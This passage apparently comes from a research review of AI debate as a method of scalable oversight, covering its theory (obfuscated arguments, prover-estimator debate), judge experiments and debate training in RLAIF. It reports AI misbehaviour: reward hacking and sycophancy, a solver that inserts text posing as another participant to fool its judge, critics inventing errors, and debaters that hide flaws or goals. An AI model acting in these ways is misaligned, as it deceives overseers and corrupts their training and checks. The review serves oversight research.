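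The assumption that the honest debater can find the flaw has caused the most trouble in theoretical work on debate. The shop's challenger can find the false half because adding up the figures is easy. The challenger in the PSPACE theorem has unlimited computing power, so it can always find the flaw. Real debaters have limited computing power, and on hard questions they can't find flaws just by doing easy checks.

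### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know is wrong, but in which neither can find the false step. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but there is no known efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest claimant says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factors. The challenger knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it would have to factor the number to say which. If it guesses, it will almost certainly dispute a number that isn't a factor, and lose.

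Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find. They were more concerned about the physics questions in their human debates. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every one of those questions. Honest arguments were no easier to check. Two of them had more than 20 claims even when only partly laid out, and one mistake could undermine the whole argument. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a long argument in which every step checked looks sound, while one debater insists there is a flaw somewhere and the other denies it.

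If the challenger can't name the false step, the judge has to search for it. When one step in 1,000 is false, checking 100 at random finds it only 10% of the time. Checking all 1,000 would find it, but a judge who wrongly rejects one sound step in 1,000 on average would then reject a sound argument 63% of the time. More checks therefore make a false claim less likely to pass but a true claim more likely to be rejected, a trade-off that *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses for a person questioning a single language model. A challenger that can point to the flaw reduces the search to one check, so losing that ability removes much of the benefit of debate.

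Opposed rewards don't solve this problem, because the challenger is already rewarded for exposing the lie. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify. In that case, the debaters could simply write out their full arguments and have a model check every step.

### Doubly-efficient debate

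In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accept part of that conclusion. Their claimant writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, and the challenger names a step it believes is wrong. The judge checks only that step. In the shop's case, the claimant would list a running total after each of the 1,024 figures, and the challenger would point to the first line where the total is wrong.

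The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T, only slightly faster than T itself. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. The honest debater can find any error by redoing the steps one at a time, so it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

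Those steps may include questions of human judgment, which the theory treats as a black box that debaters and judges can consult but not analyse. A classic theorem shows that a single powerful agent can prove any PSPACE claim to a polynomial-time checker, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that it fails when the computation depends on a black box. Debate uses two debaters because competition between agents avoids this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since developed single-agent methods for such computations, so competition may not be the only solution.

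People also disagree, so the method has a version for uncertain judgments. Suppose a researcher wants to combine the published studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The claimant excludes one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the challenger objects, the judge polls a group of raters. The claimant wins if the share that finds a flaw is close enough to three quarters. When the argument depends on chance, the two debaters generate random numbers jointly. Otherwise, a liar could choose a series of chance events that are each plausible but together extremely unlikely, a problem that Irving and colleagues had left open.

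The guarantee here requires that small errors in judgment do not add up to a large error in the conclusion. If no judgment's probability changes by more than ε, the final answer's probability must change by at most K × ε, for some number K. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises this figure. The number of human judgments needed grows with K², and if K is constant, it no longer depends on the length of the argument. But with the constants in the published method, settling one objection would take about 20 million judgments even when K is 1. A tighter analysis might reduce this number greatly.

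The method also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately and, more restrictively, that the claimant can write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that is short when written for an AI judge may be far too long to produce when written for a human judge. For the shop's payment change, the coding agent would have to explain every piece of code in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

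### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting a claim into parts, but no longer requires the challenger to find the flaw. One agent, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into smaller claims. A second agent, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks one claim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. In the last round, the judge compares the estimator's probability with human judgment.

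The prover gets a reward proportional to the estimator's error, but only if it correctly says whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose the prover divides a false argument into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither agent can tell which. The estimator treats each claim as equally likely to be the single false one, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to about 1 point. The prover therefore gets very little reward for an obfuscated argument, even though nobody has found the false step.

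The rules must also protect an honest prover from an estimator that doubts everything. An estimator that gives false probabilities must either keep them until the final round, when human judgment contradicts them, or change them along the way. The prover earns a reward for spotting such a change. Rewards grow each round, so the reward for catching the estimator late outweighs any earlier losses.

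This protection works only for "stable" arguments. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being misjudged, the probability of reaching the wrong conclusion must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is ideally small. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Reversing that majority would require misjudging a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. By contrast, a proof fails if any step is false, so a proof split into 1,000 steps at once has a ρ of 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical proofs with software and using debate for less precise claims.

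An honest prover that can answer all the smaller claims and has a stable argument with d levels earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For any prover, including one that uses unstable or obfuscated arguments, there is an estimator that limits the average reward to

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that more computation can reduce. Lying therefore doesn't pay, and an unstable argument may simply fail to earn the prover a reward even when it is true. The 2025 version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which a revision in July 2026 corrected.

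The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/4,096, so training would need thousands of debates to distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. This factor exceeds a billion for ten claims, so a prover could not present 1,000 studies in one split. The guarantee also applies to average rewards across many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but gives no practical way to build it, because the construction uses the true answers.

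### Whether debaters can learn to win

Training would have to find such an estimator, and it may never find a winning strategy even if one exists. Irving and colleagues also worried that training might cycle between honesty and lying. Two agents could become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study learning through debate. Their debaters face a series of questions without knowing in advance which arguments the judge will accept. After each debate they see the judge's verdict, but never the true answer. A round counts as a mistake if the claimant gives the wrong answer, whatever the judge decides.

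The challenger's reward affects how often the claimant is wrong. If designers score the challenger by how often it would lose in the worst case, that case is a claimant that always has the right answer and an unbeatable argument. Every strategy does equally badly against it, so a challenger that always agrees with the claimant counts as optimal. In one small example, this leaves the claimant wrong in at least a quarter of rounds on average, however long training lasts. If the score counts only the losses the challenger could have avoided, the claimant makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average over all of training.

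Even with this better score, opposed debaters can learn less well than cooperating ones. Lechner and colleagues construct a problem on which opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. On some of its questions the claimant can't avoid losing half the time, so a strategy that also gets half of the easy questions wrong still counts as optimal. The problem is artificial, and the result doesn't prove that opposition usually hinders learning.

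Mistakes by the judge may be a more common problem. Suppose cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but the actual judge gives k wrong verdicts. On some problems, every learner then makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. By contrast, a learner given the true answers, except for k wrong ones, can keep its mistakes close to k over a long run. So a judge that is wrong in 1% of debates could train a claimant that is wrong much more often.

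Lechner and colleagues suggest developing training methods with cooperating agents. Their analysis assumes that both agents are trying to learn the right answer, which an overseer can't take for granted. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honesty but rejected the idea because the judge has no independent test of honesty and the agents could support each other's lies.

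## Whether debate helps a weaker judge decide correctly

The theory of judged debate assumes that the judge will recognise a flaw when a debater points it out. In the first experiments on this, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people short arguments for competing answers to hard reading-comprehension questions. Neither one nor two rounds of argument made the readers more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read the passage but hid it from the judge, a setup that *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) calls information-asymmetric debate. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the passage and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges,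 and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate still beat consultancy, but by a smaller margin, and whether it beat a judge answering alone depended on the task.

When the judge can't see the passage, debate can help simply by bringing out evidence. The judge starts close to guessing, so one decisive quotation can settle the question. A consultant defending the wrong answer can leave that quotation out, and Zhang and colleagues note that many human judges went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent has a strong incentive to supply it, but has less to add when judges can read the passage. Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the early gains came from finding evidence rather than checking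 it better. A harder test is whether debate helps a judge who has all the evidence but is less able than the debaters to assess it.

### A judge who can see the problem and the answer

Elasky and colleagues ran this harder test on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids. In debate, one copy of a stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution. Another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. Consultancy was the same without the critic. The last column of the table shows how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict, first under consultancy and then under debate.

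| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

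The three large gains are statistically significant, although the puzzle results are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus runs from 6 to 26 points. In these three pairings, debate lowered the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points and left the false rejection rate about the same. Extra computation does not seem to explain the benefit on the programming problems, because adding a second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate solution, made no significant difference to one Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points in the other.

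Debate helped in three of the five pairings, where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic and judge had almost the same macro-F1. In all five pairings, the debaters tended to be better at checking solutions than at solving problems, so this alone was not enough for debate to help.

When debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's, so accepting the critic's verdict without a judge would have worked about as well. A separate judge is worth adding mainly when the critic might be dishonest. The critics in these experiments were free to give their own verdicts, so the results do not show how well the judges would perform with a deceptive critic.

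Even a good critic helps little if the judge doesn't check its claims. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a problem that asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases, found no fault and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the root. With three nodes, the sum must be at least 5, so a sum of 3 is impossible, but the program would still try to produce it. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict.

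In another problem, the program gave a wrong answer when n was zero, and the critic said so. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks and confidently dismissed the objection. The checks looked thorough, as the small reviewer's did in Tanveer's experiment, but they included a special rule for zero that the program did not have.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the proposed conditions are based on the same five results they explain. The two pairings that showed no gain also had some of the weaker models, so low general ability could explain both the critic's small advantage and the judge's poor checking. Debate may still have had a small effect in those two pairings, because the test Elasky and colleagues used could reliably detect only effects of at least 3 to 5 points.

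### A stronger judge, a simpler prompt and no rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues tested how much the judge's own ability mattered by reusing the transcripts from the first Qwen pairing with the 122B model as judge instead of the 35B model. They also tried both judges with a simpler prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, work through an example, and find a failing input before rejecting a program. The table gives macro-F1.

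| What the judge saw | 35B, original prompt | 35B, simpler prompt | 122B, original prompt | 122B, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Solution and critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |

Changing the judge or the prompt hardly affected scores when there was a critic, but made a large difference when there wasn't. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with the simpler prompt and to 3.3 with the stronger judge, in both cases because consultancy improved. The 7.3 figure is the better estimate of how much debate helps the weaker judge, since part of the original gap came from a prompt that made consultancy worse. That prompt demanded scepticism, which mostly made the weaker judge reject more sound programs. Telling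 a judge to check carefully therefore doesn't reliably make it check well.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without them 94–99% of the time. A system used only to produce verdicts can therefore save money by requesting one critique and no rebuttals. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which these experiments did not cover.

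Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before relying on this kind of debate. The online shop could take past payment changes known to be sound or faulty and have the critic and the judge assess them separately. If the judge's macro-F1 is 0.72 and the critic's is 0.73, debate will probably add little. If the critic scores 0.85 instead, the shop should run some short debates and read the judge's reasoning to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or only summarises them.

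The audit needs cases with known answers, so it is hardest to do on open-ended work, where judges most need help. The objections also have to be relevant to the verdict. In pilot debates on mathematics problems graded only by their final answers, models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic could correctly point out a faulty step even when the final answer was right.

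### Judges with prior beliefs

Judges may know the answer before a debate starts, or hold a mistaken belief that the debate has to correct. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded judges' answers before and after each debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. They recruited 507 people, about half of whom held a correct general belief about their topic and half a mistaken one. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed, for example, will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the two statements, over three turns of up to 100 words.

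Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard from a consultant. These changes are better evidence than the final scores alone, but the groups started at different levels. The debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return toward that level. The final scores differ by about 9 points, which could be due to chance with roughly 100 people in each condition.

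Another group read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues take the similarity between this figure and the 57.6% as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the evidence is weak.

After a debate, people's more confident answers were more likely to be correct. In the pooled results, 61.3% of all answers were correct, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of answers were that confident, so an overseer would need another way to settle the rest. When several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another made no further difference.

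The results for AI judges were less consistent. Carro and colleagues tested each model unmodified and with an instruction to hold a correct or mistaken general belief. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
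| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

The paper's title is stronger than these figures support, since they include three significant improvements and no significant decline. Debate most clearly harmed a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, whose accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 47.5% when it had no assigned belief. The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so debate could improve their accuracy only a little.

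The assigned beliefs are an imperfect stand-in for real ones. Each model was instructed to answer from a given point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept a wrong answer may have been following the instruction to answer from that view. After reading debates, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate when its assigned belief was correct (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate when that belief was wrong (13.1% to 8.1%), which could mean that it was following its assigned role more closely.

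Some AI judges also discussed their verdicts in panels after reading the debate. In panels of three copies of one model, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. The judges in these panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not be the reason for the gain.

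### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people on a subject many already had strong opinions about. The researchers chose 121 true or false claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views of the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with reference sources to cite, and judges could ask questions during three rounds. Debate and consultancy each had 448 sessions.

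Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, which the paper reports as a loss of 1.3 points. Debate added about 7 points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptics, while consultancy lowered the accuracy of those with mainstream views by 7.5 points and raised that of sceptics by 5. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore larger among judges with mainstream views, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The two groups also started with nearly the same accuracy, so judges' general views were a poor guide to their errors.

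An unopposed consultant can mislead even a judge who starts out right. When the consultant argued for a false answer, such judges ended up right only 49.3% of the time. Across all consultancy sessions, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the correct answer and 37% when the consultant argued for a wrong one. Rahman and colleagues had the consultant argue for the wrong answer in about half the sessions. If the consultant had been right more than about 70% of the time and judges had responded the same way, consultancy would have matched or beaten debate.

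People also judged how likely they were to be right more accurately after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy score.

Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, reached 70.7% accuracy with debate, 19 points more than with consultancy. GPT-4o reached 69.8% with debate. This rose to 78.5% when it took on the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs and the debaters knew what these were. But GPT-4o was also the debater, so its scores are weak evidence of how a weaker judge would do.

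### Letting the two sides agree

A debater who has to keep defending a wrong answer may mislead a judge who can't follow the argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the two models try to settle their dispute instead. Each looks for the crux, the premise or step on which they differ, and may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. The exchange stops when they agree or after five turns. The judge then reads it and gives an answer.

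Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 expert-level questions where two strong models had disagreed and exactly one of them was right. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives the judges' average accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judged debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
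| Stronger consultant's first answer, with no judge | 64.6% |

Debate looks much better than the judge alone, but that is mostly because of how Jiang and colleagues chose the questions. One of the two debaters was always right, so picking between them at random would give 50%. Debate did no better than this on average. Disagreement resolution did do better, but simply taking the first answer of the stronger consultant in each pair would have done better still. (Someone using the method on new questions would need to know in advance which consultant that was.)

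The judge also did very little to resolve disagreements, which the two models mostly settled between themselves. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in all but two of 607. Most of the method's errors came from what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which the model with the right answer gives way and both settle on the wrong one. GPT-4o switched to the other model's answer in 86% of its recorded moves, sometimes correcting an error and sometimes abandoning a right answer.

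In a comparison across three levels of judge, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points more accurate than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate for the two stronger levels. A judge that can follow an argument is less accurate when the models settle it themselves. These differences are fairly small and come from a single pair of consultants, but they fit the finding that the judge rarely overruled the models when they agreed.

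Jiang and colleagues assume that both consultants are trying to find the truth. They argue that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. But if two models agreed on a false answer in disagreement resolution, a judge that approves nearly every agreement would hardly scrutinize it. Debate at least rewards one of the models for objecting.

### Judges who fall further behind

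If debate is to be useful for supervising future systems, it has to keep working as the debaters pull ahead of the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. If the overseen model's rating in a game is D points above the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

so a 400-point gap leaves it with a 9% chance. Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings for skill as a judge and skill as a debater. They compared these with its general ability, which they took from a public leaderboard where people rate chatbots.

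On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, models with stronger general abilities were better judges but no better at winning debates. A likely reason is that a stronger model argues both true and false answers more skilfully, so the improvements cancel out. This is encouraging because it suggests more capable debaters need not be harder to judge. But a stronger judge would know more of the answers beforehand, so its higher rating does not show that it makes better use of the debate. On BoolQ, another question set, ratings for both roles changed little with model strength.

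Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead in general ability, allowing for a chain of overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger model, where this improved the odds. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and far lower for the other three games, including 13.5% for finding a hidden opponent and 10.0% for spotting sabotaged code. The comparison favours debate because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. Debate's success rate is only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing, and the estimate moves towards 50% as the ability gap widens.

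These estimates extend straight lines fitted to 2025 models playing assigned roles, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The decline can be reconciled with the finding by Elasky and colleagues that judges gained most when the critic was well ahead of them. Engels and colleagues estimated how often the judge would be right, while Elasky and colleagues measured how much the critic improved on consultancy. When the gap is wide, the critic can have more to contribute and the judge can still be unable to follow it.

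### Why the results conflict

Debate may therefore work best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. Carro and colleagues see this pattern in the results of Kenton and colleagues, where debate could reduce accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. The results for Carro and colleagues' own AI judges roughly fit the pattern, since debate helped GPT-5.2 but not the small models. The results for their human judges fit less well, because people improved despite presumably being the least capable relative to the debaters. People and language models differ in other ways, and judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for a model trained to answer questions directly. Elasky and colleagues provide the best evidence on judge strength, because they replaced the Qwen judge while keeping the debates exactly the same. However, they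 compared only two judges, and neither was much weaker than the debaters.

Whether debate helps also depends on what the judge lacks. Khan and colleagues' human judges answered questions about a passage they could not see, and a debater could help them by quoting it. Rahman and colleagues report that these judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Most of Carro and colleagues' larger AI judges already knew the answer. Those assigned a mistaken belief had to give it up, and a new quotation may not persuade them to do so. The judges in Jiang and colleagues' experiment could read the whole question but lacked the expertise to answer it, and debate left them guessing between two answers.

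Studies also differ in how debaters get their positions. Carro and colleagues assigned one debater the false statement and required it to stay consistent, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. Jiang and colleagues' debaters defended answers they had reached themselves, so the wrong side may have argued more convincingly. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with the proposer, so a correct solution did not have to face an invented objection. Letting the judge ask questions appears to matter less, as it made no significant difference in their preliminary tests.

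Whether debate helps a weak judge may depend most on the subject, because the judge needs something it can check. If a debater claims that a program fails on a particular input, the judge can check this with a short calculation. A dispute between experts over a point in physics may offer no such check, so the judge has to decide which explanation sounds more plausible, and a wrong answer can sound as plausible as a right one.

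## Training a model against a critic

A judge's wrong verdict can do more harm when a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts than when the judge rules on a single answer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model answers a question, an AI judge scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The method suits tasks that have no answer key, such as summarising long documents. The judge's random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but its systematic errors don't. A model that learns to exploit a systematic error can raise its score on many questions without getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking.

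If a judge gives higher marks to answers that agree with the user, training against it makes the model more sycophantic. Training also produces more boasting and misleading claims if the judge rewards them. Judges can be sycophantic themselves. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, sided with a consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was defending the right answer only half the time. Even if the judge accepted every right answer, it also accepted 44% of the wrong ones.

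Suppose a model solves 60% of its problems, and the judge passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The model's average score is 0.65. The model then learns a writing style that gets 90% of its wrong answers passed. Its score rises to 0.93, though it still solves only 60% of the problems. With the judge's original pass rates, it would have to solve about 97% to score that high. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls from 0.77 to 0.10. A rising score with a falling MCC is a good sign of reward hacking, but calculating MCC requires knowing which answers are right, and developers who rely on an AI judge usually don't know that.

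Judged debate adds a critic that gains whatever reward the solver loses. If the solver starts covering up errors with confident language, the critic can get more reward by pointing them out. The critic also keeps learning, so unlike a fixed judge, it can adapt to new tricks.

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show a benefit from this kind of training. Their debaters, based on Llama-3-8B, argued about short stories that the judge could not read. Training them to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to persuade the judge did not help. But most of debate's advantage disappeared when the judge read two consultants' speeches for opposite answers side by side, so much of it came from seeing both sides rather than from rebuttal. The debaters were assigned answers to defend, so training could change how well they argued but not which answers they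 gave.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems and let it choose its own answers. They used half of the problems for training and half for testing. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

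One model plays both solver and critic, with different instructions for each role. As the solver, it reasons privately and then writes a solution. As the critic, it reads the problem and the solution and writes a critique of limited length. The judge reads the problem, solution and critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If r is the share of votes for the solver, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r, so six votes out of eight for the solver give rewards of 0.75 and 0.25. Both rewards are then used to update the model.

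Kenton and colleagues compared training against a critic with training on the judge's votes without a critic, and with training on the true answers, which serves as an approximate ceiling. In the two setups that didn't train on the true answers, they used those answers only to measure the results.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
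| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance from the baseline to the ceiling that a method covers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

That is 45% of a small gap, or about two points. The percentage is also sensitive to the ceiling, which comes from a single training run. If the ceiling were 75.9%, the bottom of its confidence interval, the same two points would be about 65% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

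The results after the peak matter more, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy declined while its reward kept rising. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak, which is safer than having to stop training at the right moment. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver and the learning rate had to be four times lower.

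Without a critic, the solver also learned to add text posing as another participant in the process. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not learn to add such text, though it still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

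Irving and colleagues worried that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues played solvers and critics from nearby stages of training against each other. Both improved at first, then levelled off by about 40% of the way through training, and showed no clear cycles.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

In a harder test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. The judge's MCC then held up best when the solver could rebut the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the solver was nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as it was under the normal judge with a critique alone. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal did not help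 the normal judge.

Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals at test time, so rebuttals may be worth including mainly during training with a weak judge. They did not make the exchange more honest. With the weakened judge, critics invented errors and quotations, and solvers replied in emphatic, accusing language. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it saw both sides, which Kenton and colleagues call only a tentative point in favour of longer debates.

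### Models instructed to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training brought it to about the same peak as before, both with and without a critic. The solver stopped following the instruction, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win votes. Debate again gave the higher peak and kept the judge more accurate. In another run with the weakened judge, the researchers instructed both the solver and the critic to mislead. The solver's accuracy still recovered, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them.

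Kenton and colleagues point out that this is a mild test. A model can easily unlearn an instruction in a prompt, but a model that had acquired its own goal might hide that goal during training.

The rewards also overrode good instructions. The critic's usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against every solution. It pointed out some real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled about wording. Such a critic could help train a good solver and still make a poor reviewer, because it would object to sound work.

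### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic can hack the reward too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour long responses. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though the solver's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrain them. A word limit is a crude way to do this because it also leaves less room to explain a subtle error.

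A separate experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the judge is part of the problem. They kept the solver fixed and rewarded the critic based on the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, but it improved slowly when it had to persuade the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or it may have changed its verdicts too rarely.

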